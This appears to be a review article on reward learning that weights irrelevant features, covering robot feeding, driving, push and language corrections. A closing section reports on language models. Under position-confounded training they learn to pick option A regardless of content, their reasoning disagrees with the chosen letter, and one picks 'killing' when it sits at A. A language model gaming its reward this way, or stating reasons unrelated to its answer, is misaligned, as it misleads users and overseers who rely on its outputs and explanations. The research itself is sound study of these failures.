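Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding because the main fault involved a relevant feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Most trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Asking a person to mark the relevant features wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because they would have marked the spoon's position as relevant.

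More comparisons helped in some tasks. In Feeding, the success rate rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with 52,326, but in Itch Scratching it never rose above 1.3%. Scratching depends on a combination of contact, movement and force, each of which matters only in some situations. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues gave the network a ready-made feature for whether the robot had just scratched.

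They also tried collecting comparisons while the agent was learning, which should expose behaviour such as spinning. Over 50 rounds, they compared the agent's latest trajectories with each other and with the old ones, then updated the reward. The network still predicted preferences well, but the agent still performed poorly. Penalising the agent for leaving familiar states made it perform worse.

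### Noisy answers and missing features

People make mistakes when they compare trajectories. Tien and colleagues simulated a judge who chose at random according to the preference formula, so mistakes were common only when two trajectories were almost equally good. This judge mislabelled just under 3% of pairs. A network trained on the judge's answers was at least as accurate on new comparisons as one trained on perfect answers, but the resulting agent did far worse. In these tests, one network with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5% accuracy that was trained on less data.

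They also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards in Feeding, where 0 means the two are equivalent. The reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect answers on states like those in the comparisons (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that agents reached while learning (0.164 against 0.130). Even a developer who knew the true reward could therefore pick the worse network by comparing the two on the wrong states.

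Hiding a relevant feature hurt performance more. When the network had no information about what happened to the food, the success rate in Feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The network had put extra weight on the spoon's position and on features with no bearing on the true reward, such as the angle of one joint. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, because that reward still accounted for the food. Anyone removing features from a learned reward therefore has to be careful, since removing a relevant one can shift weight onto irrelevant ones.

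### A car rewarded for facing away from its goal

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) collected judgements from 62 people. One of their four tasks was to drive a simulated car around obstacles to a goal. Each participant watched ten pairs of short videos per task and rated from 0 to 10 which car had done better.

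They wanted a reward that people could read, so they learned it as a decision tree. Their method has three main steps:

1. Estimate a score for each trajectory from the ratings.
2. Divide the score equally among the trajectory's time steps.
3. Build the tree from questions about the state, such as whether the goal is at least 5.84 units away, that group time steps with similar scores. The average score in each group becomes the reward for being in that kind of state. A last pass removes questions that add little.

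The resulting tree gave a car far from the goal and near the middle of the area a positive reward for facing roughly 125 degrees or more away from the goal, and a negative reward for any smaller angle. Many successful cars had first driven away from the goal to get round an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones had driven straight at the goal and got stuck against an obstacle.

A small example shows how the second step turns this into a reward. Suppose a successful trajectory has a score of 1 and lasts ten steps, four facing away from the goal and six facing it. A failed one has a score of −1 and is stuck facing the goal for all ten steps. Each step gets 0.1 in the first trajectory and −0.1 in the second. The average for facing away is 0.1, and the average for facing the goal is (6 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.1) ÷ 16 = −0.025. The method therefore rewards facing away from the goal, even if no participant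 liked cars that do so.

The tree also penalised leaving a narrow corridor that ran straight ahead of and behind the starting point. The car always started facing right, so it reached goals on that side more easily, and most successful trajectories ran straight forward. Some trained cars reached the goal, but others barely left the corridor. In one late episode, the car drove straight ahead with the goal behind it and still received a learned reward in the top 10%.

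The bias in the recorded trajectories, which Bewley and Lecue blame, can't fully explain the result. When a program with access to the true reward judged trajectories from the same recordings, the resulting cars drove as well as the car that had produced the recordings. The human answers may explain the difference. A question about touching an obstacle would have captured the real reason for failure, and Bewley and Lecue suggest that participants may not have penalised collisions consistently. The choice of videos may also have mattered, since the survey picked pairs at random while the program's later pairs depended on its earlier answers.

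Watching the cars would have revealed a problem, but the tree showed exactly which condition earned the reward. A developer could then correct that branch or collect trajectories that break the link between the condition and the reward. However, the researchers interpreted the tree themselves and had to work out from the obstacles why the branch existed.

### Approving the reasons behind a reward

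*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) makes this kind of inspection part of training. In its framework, REVEALE, the agent presents an explanation of its reward and a person accepts or rejects it. In the paper's example, a car has learned from recordings of drivers who stopped for pedestrians walking dogs. The recordings contain no dogs on their own. Four rewards fit the recordings, and the table shows what each would have the car do.

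| What is in the road | In the recordings? | Stop for pedestrians | Stop for pedestrians with dogs | Stop for pedestrians or dogs | Stop for any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian with dogs | yes | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| pedestrian alone | no | stop | drive | stop | stop |
| dog alone | no | drive | drive | stop | stop |
| plastic bag | no | drive | drive | drive | stop |

The designers want the car to stop for pedestrians or dogs. The algorithm works as follows:

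1. Use ranked trajectories to calculate how probable each possible reward is, and select the most probable one.
2. Choose some test states from the recordings. For each, display the reward and an attribution that says how much each feature contributed to it.
3. Ask the person to approve or reject each explanation. After a rejection, the person either supplies the correct attribution or compares the rejected one with an explanation of another probable reward, and picks the better.
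4. Recalculate the probabilities, ruling out rewards whose explanations don't fit the answers. Repeat until the person approves every explanation.

Suppose the car has learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs. In a state with both a pedestrian and a dog, its explanation gives "dog" a low weight. The person rejects this explanation and prefers one that gives weight to pedestrians and dogs separately. The correction uses a familiar scene, so nobody has to think of the stray-dog case beforehand.

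If the attribution is the gradient and the reward is a weighted sum of features, a person who could write down the correct weights would settle the matter with one answer. Choosing between two explanations takes longer. Under idealised conditions, each choice rules out half of the remaining rewards on average, so removing *x* per cent of them takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

choices, or about seven for 99%. The proof assumes that the explanations are random, which Mahmud and colleagues say may not hold in practice. Their experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

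They tested the method in five small simulated settings, each with a gap or misleading link in the training data:

- In WaterWorld, water is always in the same places.
- DogWalk is the example of the car and the dogs.
- In LavaLand, lava never appears.
- In AVNav, a route-planning task, roads with good mobile reception also tend to have many accidents.
- In CoinRush, coins and enemies always have the same colours.

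The table gives average true rewards in new situations where these patterns no longer hold. The methods in the two middle columns use choices between explanations. A saliency map here is the gradient without its signs.

| Setting | Ranked trajectories only | With gradients | With saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
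| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Feedback on gradients brought the reward close to the best possible in four of the settings. Saliency maps worked well in WaterWorld, where the learner only had to find out whether water or location mattered. In DogWalk, the car did worse with saliency maps than with no feedback on explanations, because a map can show that dogs matter without showing whether the car should stop for them.

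More trajectories did not replace this feedback. Mahmud and colleagues varied the number of trajectories from 2 to 2,048 and found that accuracy in new situations stopped improving after 128 for weighted sums and 1,024 for neural networks. The additional trajectories came from the same source, so they still contained no lone dogs.

The method's weak point is its reliance on accurate human feedback. Mahmud and colleagues assume such feedback and describe no human participants, so their results show how much correct answers help but not whether people can give them. Someone may find it easy to say that dogs should count, but hard to choose between two lists of numbers that are both partly wrong. *REVEALE*, their earlier workshop paper, also lets the person decline to answer. For a neural network, each explanation covers only one state, and approving it doesn't guarantee that the network has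 the right reason in other states. As with Pong, an attribution can also look sensible when the agent uses the feature wrongly.

### Asking which feature decided

Basu and colleagues ask people for their own reasons. After each comparison, the person names the feature that contributed most to their preference. Basu and colleagues treat the answer as evidence about the weights, using a formula much like the one for comparisons:

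P(person names feature f) = exp(β × w_f × d_f) / Σᵢ exp(β × wᵢ × dᵢ)

where w_f is the feature's weight, d_f is the size of the difference in that feature between the two trajectories, and β is higher for people who make fewer mistakes.

This can separate the three rewards for the toy box, which comparisons of the same two boxes could not. Suppose β is 1 and the three rewards are equally likely at first. A person is 98% likely to name size if all the weight is on size, 50% likely if it is evenly split, and 2% likely if it is all on colour. When the person names size, the probabilities of the three rewards become 65%, 33% and 1%. The person has said only that size mattered more, so it takes further answers to be confident that colour has no weight.

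Ten students with driving experience tested the method. Each student answered 20 comparisons without a question about features and 20 with one, and the method learned a reward for a simulated car from each set. The students then watched both cars in ten new situations and chose the one trained with feature questions 74% of the time. They gave two answers instead of one when a comparison included a feature question, so part of the gain may come from the extra information and effort rather than from naming features.

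In a pilot study, people compared trajectories more reliably when they had to name a feature, with an estimated β for comparisons of 5.65 instead of 1.6. This may be because the method chose pairs that differed in only a few ways. Simulations suggested that people should be allowed to answer "I don't know", because guessing the reason can do more harm than giving no answer.

The seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars, were all plausible reasons for a driver's preference. The study therefore shows that reasons help a robot learn how much legitimate features matter, but it doesn't test whether reasons remove the influence of an irrelevant feature. A feature question also doesn't show the person what the robot has learned. If the robot gives weight to a feature the person would never think of, the person can only counter it indirectly, by naming the real reason. REVEALE displays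 the weight directly, but the person then has to judge an explanation they didn't write.

### Reasons in words and better comparisons

Basu and colleagues' method needs a list of features that people can understand. Hwang and colleagues let people give a reason in ordinary language, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model converts the reason into a direction in the space that the reward network uses to represent trajectories. The method splits each trajectory's representation into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it, and trains the first part to explain the preference. In the strict version, the second part has to give both trajectories the same reward. If the second part represents colour, red and blue boxes must then receive the same reward, which removes the weight on "red".

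When test conditions changed, this method predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as methods without it. The strict version assumes that only the stated reason matters, but someone who mentions only the size of the box may also have noticed that the arm nearly knocked over a cup. When many reasons could be involved, Hwang and colleagues recommend a looser version, in which the stated reason only has to matter more than everything else.

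Two studies from 2026 have the robot tell people which feature it is unsure about. In the user study for *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), which collected 216 demonstrations, some participants learned the name of this feature before they demonstrated the task. They concentrated on it but controlled the other features less carefully. A robot that learns from such a demonstration could mistake this carelessness for a preference, and correct one feature's weight while making others less accurate.

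*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of explanation before asking people to compare trajectories. In its user study, participants answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks. In some conditions, they first read which feature, a laptop or a person, the robot had not learned enough about. Comparisons may avoid the side effect because the robot produces both trajectories, but naming one feature could still lead people to overlook the others.

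People may not need to give reasons if the comparisons are good enough. *CRED* (2026) describes a method that designs environments and uses counterfactual reasoning to choose what to compare. Participants made only six comparisons per task. In a tabletop task, the rewards learned from these had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other ways of choosing comparisons. Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier to judge.

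For the toy box, one comparison between a large blue box and a small red one would be as useful as a stated reason. The true rewards in the *CRED* study were weighted sums of features that the researchers had defined, so it is possible to look for situations where those features don't vary together. The feeding robot would be harder to correct this way, because its network had the right feature but rewarded the wrong values of it.

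## Robot arms that learn too much from a push

People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it works. A push usually changes several things about the movement, including some that the person didn't mean to change. A robot that learns from all of these changes can give weight to an irrelevant feature, even if its weights were right before the push. The correction itself causes this error, whereas the delivery robot's weight on the red van came from a coincidence in old recordings.

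### From a push to new weights

Most robot arms that work near people treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues argue that people often push because the robot is doing its task wrong, and that the robot should therefore change its reward. The article includes work they first presented in 2017 and 2018.

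In their main example, an arm carries a cup of coffee to a table. Its reward is a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to the table and distance from a laptop, each totalled along the path. The robot learns in four steps:

1. It plans the path with the highest reward under its current weights.
2. When someone pushes the arm, it bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed. It treats the bent path as the one the person wanted.
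3. It compares the feature totals of the two paths and changes its weights accordingly.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

The rule for the third step is

new weights = old weights + α × (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

where Φ is the list of feature totals and α is the step size. The rule comes from a trade-off. The robot looks for weights *w* that give the bent path a much higher reward than the planned one, but that stay close to the old weights. If ΔΦ is the difference in feature totals, a single push leads the robot to maximise

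w · ΔΦ − ‖w − w_old‖² / (2α)

and this is highest at w = w_old + α × ΔΦ.

Changing the reward lets the robot generalise. If someone pushes the cup lower over one table, the robot will also carry it lower over the next. But the robot also generalises from the accidental part of a push.

Ten people tested the method on a real arm with seven joints. They used less force and spent less time correcting it than they did with an arm that only gave way and sprang back. The robot had only one weight to learn in each task, so a push couldn't teach it about the wrong feature.

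### One push, two changes

Suppose the robot has two weights, both starting at 0, and a step size of 1. Its height feature rises as the cup gets closer to the table, and its laptop feature rises as the cup moves away from the laptop. Someone pushes the arm down, wanting only to lower the cup, but the arm also swings slightly to one side. The push raises the height feature by 0.6 and the laptop feature by 0.2.

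The full update, which Losey and colleagues call all-at-once learning, changes both weights. Their alternative, one-at-a-time learning, changes only the weight of the feature that the person most likely meant to correct. The table shows how the two methods affect a later choice between a direct path and a detour. The direct path has feature totals of 0.5 for height and 0.1 for the laptop, and the detour has totals of 0.4 and 0.9.

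| Update | Height weight | Laptop weight | Reward for direct path | Reward for detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all at once | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.42 | detour |
| one at a time | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 | direct path |

After the full update, the robot steers away from a laptop that nobody mentioned. It also fails the counterfactual test, because moving the laptop would change the robot's path even though the person would want it to stay the same. To correct this, the person has to push the arm back towards the laptop, which may change its height again.

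To guess which feature the person meant, the robot considers each one in turn. If the person wanted to change only the weight of feature *i*, an ideal push would change the feature totals in the same direction as changing that weight would. Calling this direction J_i, Losey and colleagues assume that

P(ΔΦ given that the person meant feature i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|)

Calculating J_i takes too long during a push, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The rule then simplifies to updating only the weight of the feature that changed the most. This works only if the features are on comparable scales, since otherwise a change of units could change which weight the robot updates.

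The guess can be uncertain. In the example, the formula gives exp(0.6) = 1.82 for height and exp(0.2) = 1.22 for the laptop. If both features were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the person meant the height is about 60%. The robot nevertheless updates the height weight as though the chance were 100%.

### What happened when people pushed

Losey and colleagues first compared the rules in simulation. The simulated person wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This person had to correct the all-at-once robot during an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot. When the person pushed perfectly, both robots behaved the same.

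Twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, then tried both rules on the real arm. The robot's features were the length of the path, the cup's distance from the table and its angle. In one task, only the weight for distance from the table was wrong. In the other, the weight for the cup's angle was wrong too. Participants saw the path they were supposed to teach, and knew the robot's features and which rule it was using.

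One-at-a-time learning did better when both weights were wrong. The final weights were closer to the true weights, and the path the robot would plan from them was closer to the true path. When only the table weight was wrong, the robot kept the cup's angle closer to the ideal but ended up at a worse distance from the table.

In both tasks, one-at-a-time learning led to fewer updates in the wrong direction. Participants also felt the robot was better at learning what they intended, and that they had less to undo. But they didn't use significantly less time or force on their corrections, and didn't feel significantly more successful at teaching the task.

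The rule learns only one thing at a time, yet it did better when people had two things to teach. It chooses again at every time step, so a series of pushes can teach it both. But it loses information when one push is meant to make two changes. If the person in the example had also wanted the cup further from the laptop, the robot would have ignored that part of the push, and the person would have had to push again.

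The failure is more serious when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If a push lowers the cup slightly but tilts it a lot, the robot learns only about the tilt. This could explain why table distance was worse in the simpler task, although Losey and colleagues did not test this.

### When the robot lacks the feature

Both rules assume that the person cares about a feature on the robot's list. Suppose the list includes the cup's height above the table but not its angle. Someone twists the arm to straighten the cup and lowers the cup in the process. Height is the only listed feature that changed, so even with the one-at-a-time rule, the robot concludes that the person wanted the cup lower.

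Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, make the robot learn less from such a push. Their method asks how efficiently the push produced the changes in the known features. Someone who wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down. If a much smaller push would have lowered it just as far, the person was probably trying to do something else. The robot calculates

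confidence = k / (2λ × (‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²))

where the smallest push is the gentlest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount, *k* is the number of joints and λ sets how much people are assumed to dislike effort. If the smallest push has a size of 3 and the actual push has a size of 3.2, the difference between the squares is 1.24. If the actual push has a size of 5, the difference is 16, so the robot's confidence is about 13 times lower.

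The robot then converts this confidence into a fraction *p* between 0 and 1, which is roughly the probability that the push concerned a feature it knows. It multiplies the ordinary update by this fraction:

new weights = old weights + α × p × (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

If straightening the cup raises the height feature by 0.6 and *p* is 0.1, the height weight rises by 0.06 instead of 0.6. Bobu and colleagues estimate the confidence separately for each feature because people tend to change more than one feature by accident.

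The researchers told 12 people what to correct and used their pushes to calibrate the method. The robot's confidence was significantly higher when its list of features included the one the person was correcting. Pushes about a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot using an ordinary update would have learned from those pushes.

In a second study, another 12 people corrected either the cup's height or its angle on a robot that either had or lacked the relevant feature. When the feature was missing, the new method brought the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one than ordinary learning did, and its weights shifted less. When the feature was present, the two methods did not differ significantly, so the extra caution seems to have done little harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method.

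The method limits what the robot wrongly learns from a push, but it doesn't supply the missing feature. A robot that has no feature for the cup's angle will keep tilting the cup, however often someone straightens it.

### When a known feature stands in for a missing one

A robot can also be highly confident and wrong. In a related experiment, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide the arm by hand through a whole movement, keeping the cup away from their own body. The robot had a feature for distance from a laptop but none for distance from a person. In one arrangement, some people's movements kept the cup away from both their body and the laptop, and the robot became highly confident that they cared about distance from the laptop.

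This is the right goal for the wrong reason. As long as the laptop stays in place, a robot that avoids it also keeps the coffee away from the person. If someone moves the laptop, the robot may carry the cup close to the person's clothes. Other participants' routes avoided their body but not the laptop, and the robot's confidence stayed low when it used all 12 demonstrations together. Varied demonstrations therefore help, but a single one may not reveal the problem.

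Adding more features only partly solves the problem. Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot with a very flexible reward may always find some way to explain what a person does. The fewer pushes it fails to explain, the less often it can use low confidence to detect that it has misunderstood.

When someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop, they may also move it away from the edge of the table and lengthen its path. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lets people move the objects instead. The robot repeats exactly the same movement while the person rearranges the scene until the movement is acceptable. If they move only the laptop, they in effect run a counterfactual test for the robot, because the arm's posture, speed and path stay the same and so can't explain why the movement became acceptable.

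The researchers tested this with a laptop that the robot had to avoid and a nearby cup that didn't matter. When the corrections moved only the arm, the models learned to avoid the area where both objects had been, and none learned that the laptop was the reason. When the corrections moved the laptop, one model, which received the positions of objects relative to the gripper as ready-made inputs, learned nearly the right rule. Two others learned to avoid too wide an area. The researchers generated all the corrections themselves, so we don't yet know whether ordinary users would find it natural to correct a robot this way.

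The timing of a correction may also be informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 people. The robot's behaviour before a correction helped predict when people would step in, while the correction itself was better for inferring their goal. Timing might help rule out an irrelevant object that the arm had already been passing for some time without objection, but Wang and Fitzgerald did not test this.

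### An instruction as a mask

A short sentence can identify the relevant feature more directly than a push. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a paper on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), combines instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop" with demonstrations of a robot carrying a mug.

The robot's state consists of 19 numbers. Twelve describe the gripper's position and orientation, three give the person's position, three give the laptop's position, and one gives the table's height. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the instruction and a description of these numbers. It returns a mask with a 1 for each relevant number and a 0 for each irrelevant one. For the laptop instruction, a correct mask keeps only the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

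During training, the method adds random noise to each supposedly irrelevant number and penalises any change in the reward:

mask loss = average of Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) × |r(s with noise in number j) − r(s)|

Here *s* is a state in the demonstration, m_j is the mask's entry for number *j*, and *r* is the reward given the instruction. The factor (1 − m_j) is 0 for relevant numbers, so the penalty applies only to irrelevant ones. The total loss is

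total loss = demonstration loss + λ × mask loss

where the demonstration loss is lower when the reward explains the demonstrations better, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the reward were a plain weighted sum, a weight of 0.4 on an irrelevant number would therefore add an average of 0.2 to the mask loss for each state.

A simpler approach is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, which removes them as completely as pruning removed the opponent in Pong. This works well when the mask is perfect. But if the language model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, zeroing it prevents the reward from depending on where the laptop is, even if every demonstration steers around it. The penalty only discourages the reward from depending on the laptop's position, so training can still learn that dependence if it explains the demonstrations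 well enough.

The simulated experiments support this reasoning. Each simulated person could want the robot to seek, avoid or ignore each of five features, such as distance from the laptop or the angle of the mug, which gives 242 combinations, excluding "ignore everything". Hwang and colleagues measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two paths. With correct masks, both deletion and the penalty beat a similar network that received the instruction but no mask. With masks from GPT-4o, deletion did poorly, especially with more demonstrations, while the penalty still helped. Masked IRL beat earlier language-based methods by up to 15% and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

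Two experts guided a real arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. When the researchers then added noise to the irrelevant numbers, the rewards from Masked IRL varied less than those from the other methods. This is a direct counterfactual test, but the result isn't surprising because the training penalises almost exactly this kind of variation. The quality of the chosen paths is better evidence. Compared with the network that had no mask, the shortfall from the best available path was 59.4% smaller with correct masks and 44.8% smaller with masks from GPT-4o.

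### A driver's spoken reason

In Masked IRL, the instruction comes with a complete demonstration, but *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses language to interpret corrections as they happen. For example, a driver in a partly automated car steers away from traffic cones and says "Stay away from the cones!" Steering changes both the car's distance from the cones and its position in the lane, and the words show which change the driver wanted.

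The system calls a language model twice. The first call opens or closes a gate for each feature, depending on whether the driver's words make it relevant. The second suggests how much each weight should change and how confident the model is. For each feature, the system then calculates

new weight = old weight + (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1)

where ΔΦ is the change in the feature caused by steering, μ is the change in the weight suggested by the language model, and σ² is the uncertainty of that suggestion. Λ is the weight's resistance to change. With the settings in the paper, Λ is about 1 when the gate is open and about a million when it is closed.

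Suppose the driver's steering raises the cone-distance feature by 0.6 and lowers the lane-position feature by 0.2. The gate is open only for the cones, and σ² is 1 for both features. The language model's output adds 1 to the cone weight and nothing to the lane weight. The cone weight then rises by (0.6 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.8, the average of the changes based on the steering and the words. The lane weight falls by only 0.0000002. Learning from the steering alone would have lowered it by 0.2, making lane position count for less in the car's choices.

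Abi Nader and colleagues tested the system on four simulated roads. The table shows the error in the learned weights, where lower is better. The middle method uses the gate but not the language model's suggested changes.

| Road | Steering only | Steering with gate | QuickLAP | Reduction from steering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
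| three lanes, with another car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| four lanes, with several cars | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

The paper's headline reduction of over 70% holds only on the two simpler roads. The gate alone did little on the busier roads. It can stop an irrelevant weight from changing but can't increase the change in the right weight.

Fifteen non-experts then used a steering wheel and their own words to correct a simulated car. They found QuickLAP significantly easier to understand and more collaborative than learning from steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. They preferred it overall, and it learned significantly more accurate behaviour.

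A version that used only the language model's suggestions did about as well as the full system in simulation, but significantly worse with these drivers. People often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond directly to any of the car's features. One driver said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards an obstacle, and the system avoided the wrong update that steering alone would typically have caused. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model interpreted this correctly because there was a cone on the road.

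### When the language model is wrong about relevance

A language model can fail to rule out an irrelevant feature or rule out one that matters. Hwang and colleagues measured both errors for six simple preferences. They used clear instructions, vague ones such as "Stay away", and vague ones that another model, GPT-5, had rewritten by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path.

| Instruction | Relevant numbers that the mask ruled out | Share of the numbers kept that were irrelevant |
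|---|---|---|
| clear | 0% | 21% |
| vague | 9% | 47% |
| vague, then rewritten | 12% | 30% |

Keeping an irrelevant number was the more common error. It is also the milder one, because the robot treats that number much as it would have without a mask, and may still give it a stray weight. Rewriting the instructions reduced this error but caused the mask to rule out slightly more relevant numbers. The rewriting also relies on the demonstration, so if a person avoids the laptop by accident, "Stay away" may become "Stay away from the laptop".

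Ruling out a relevant feature does more harm. In Masked IRL, enough demonstrations can outweigh the penalty, but in QuickLAP, a closed gate keeps the feature's weight almost fixed unless the second call returns a change with near-total confidence. If the gate had closed for the cones, the driver's correction would have had almost no effect. Repeating it in the same words might not help, because the language model could make the same mistake.

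QuickLAP limits the effect of a mistaken suggestion by capping the suggested change in a weight at five times the change that steering causes in the feature. If the driver's steering doesn't affect the distance to a puddle, a misunderstood remark can't change the weight on that distance.

Even a vague remark reduced the error. Averaged over the four roads, the error was 0.514 with steering alone, 0.277 when the driver also said "Be careful", and 0.167 when the driver said "Steer clear of the cone" instead. But all the test phrases were compatible with the simulated driver's real reason, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a misleading remark. Abi Nader and colleagues also assume that the language model's confidence is a fair guide to its accuracy, and they did not test how the system performs when that assumption is wrong.

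The hardest case may be a driver who corrects the car for a reason that none of its features capture. When the language model has little confidence in its suggestions, QuickLAP relies more on the driver's steering, including any accidental changes to features with open gates. Bobu and colleagues' method would learn less from the same correction if the known features explained it poorly. A system could use both checks, but none of these experiments combined them.

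## Answer position in language models

In Masked IRL and QuickLAP, language models helped other agents work out which features mattered. A language model can itself learn to rely on an irrelevant feature, such as an answer's position in a list of options.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, published in August 2026, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar trained models on multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. A model earned the same reward whether it solved the problem or picked A without reading it.

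### Always option A

The questions came from GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote three wrong options for each problem, based on common mistakes. The researchers made two versions of the same 1,266 training questions, one with the options shuffled and one with the correct answer always at A.

They trained ten small models from three families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion) and Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion). The reinforcement learning had three stages:

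1. The model gives only a letter.
2. The model gives a letter and then its reasoning.
3. The model gives its reasoning first and then a letter.

A program rewarded the right format and the right letter, regardless of the reasoning or whether it agreed with the letter. The first stage also rewarded models for picking A before they had written any reasoning, which may have made it easier for the reasoning and the letter to disagree later.

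The test used 135 new questions with shuffled options. After training on shuffled options, Qwen2.5 1.5B got about 67% right and chose A 33% of the time. After training with the correct answer always at A, it got about 26% right, no better than guessing, and chose A 99% of the time. The same change lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 82% to 31%, and that model chose A 94% of the time. Larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate, so a model's size alone doesn't predict whether it learns to choose A by position.

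The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. Another question offered a choice between two careers, honest work or killing people for money. The model chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Swapping the options is a counterfactual test, and it shows that the model was choosing by position, not from a new preference for killing.

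### Right reasoning, wrong letter

In one test question, juice box B costs $5 more than box A, box C costs $7 more than box A, and the task is to find how much more C costs than B. Qwen2.5 3B worked out that the difference is $2, which was option D, but then chose option A.

Mishra and colleagues counted such cases in two ways. A program checked whether the last number in the reasoning was the correct answer, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table shows the share of all questions on which the reasoning passed each check but the model chose the wrong letter.

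| Model | Number check, shuffled training | Number check, always-A training | GPT-4.1-mini, shuffled training | GPT-4.1-mini, always-A training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |

The number check misses sound reasoning that ends with a different number. GPT-4.1-mini may count too many answers, since it also counted 31% of Gemma 3 1B's answers after shuffled training. The true figure for Qwen2.5 3B is probably between 19% and 66%.

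Mishra and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation because the reward was correct for every training question. Checking the labels would therefore have revealed no errors. As in CoinRun, the models learned a different goal that earned the same reward, and the correct reasoning shows that some could still do the maths. The term fits the smallest models less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, correct reasoning with a wrong letter was no more common after always-A training than after shuffled training.

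To correct the models, the researchers trained them for another 200 steps on shuffled options. The mismatch in Qwen2.5 3B, as measured by GPT-4.1-mini, fell to 0.7%. But two of the three training runs of Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on the other subjects, and this model still chose killing in 70% of attempts when killing was option A. A developer who checked only the maths questions could miss the remaining tendency to choose A.

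The correction required no human feedback on individual answers. Someone only had to realise that position was the problem, and a program could then shuffle the options.

### Right verdicts with unsound justifications

In preference-based reward learning, developers often use a language model instead of a person to compare two responses. Some of these judges, called generative reward models, write a justification before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) calls a right verdict with an unsound justification "spurious correctness".

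In one example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and gives its advice as a bulleted list, while the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but its justification is that bullet points are easier to scan. A model trained with this judge could learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

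They compared two judges on three sets of comparisons. The rates of unsound justification are shares of the right verdicts only.

| Judge | Measure | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | right verdicts | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | right verdicts | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |
| RRM-32B | unsound justifications | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | unsound justifications | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |

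Lai and colleagues used two almost equally accurate judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train separate copies of Qwen3-8B. Both copies earned steadily more reward. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of maths, science, coding and general tasks, but the average performance of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

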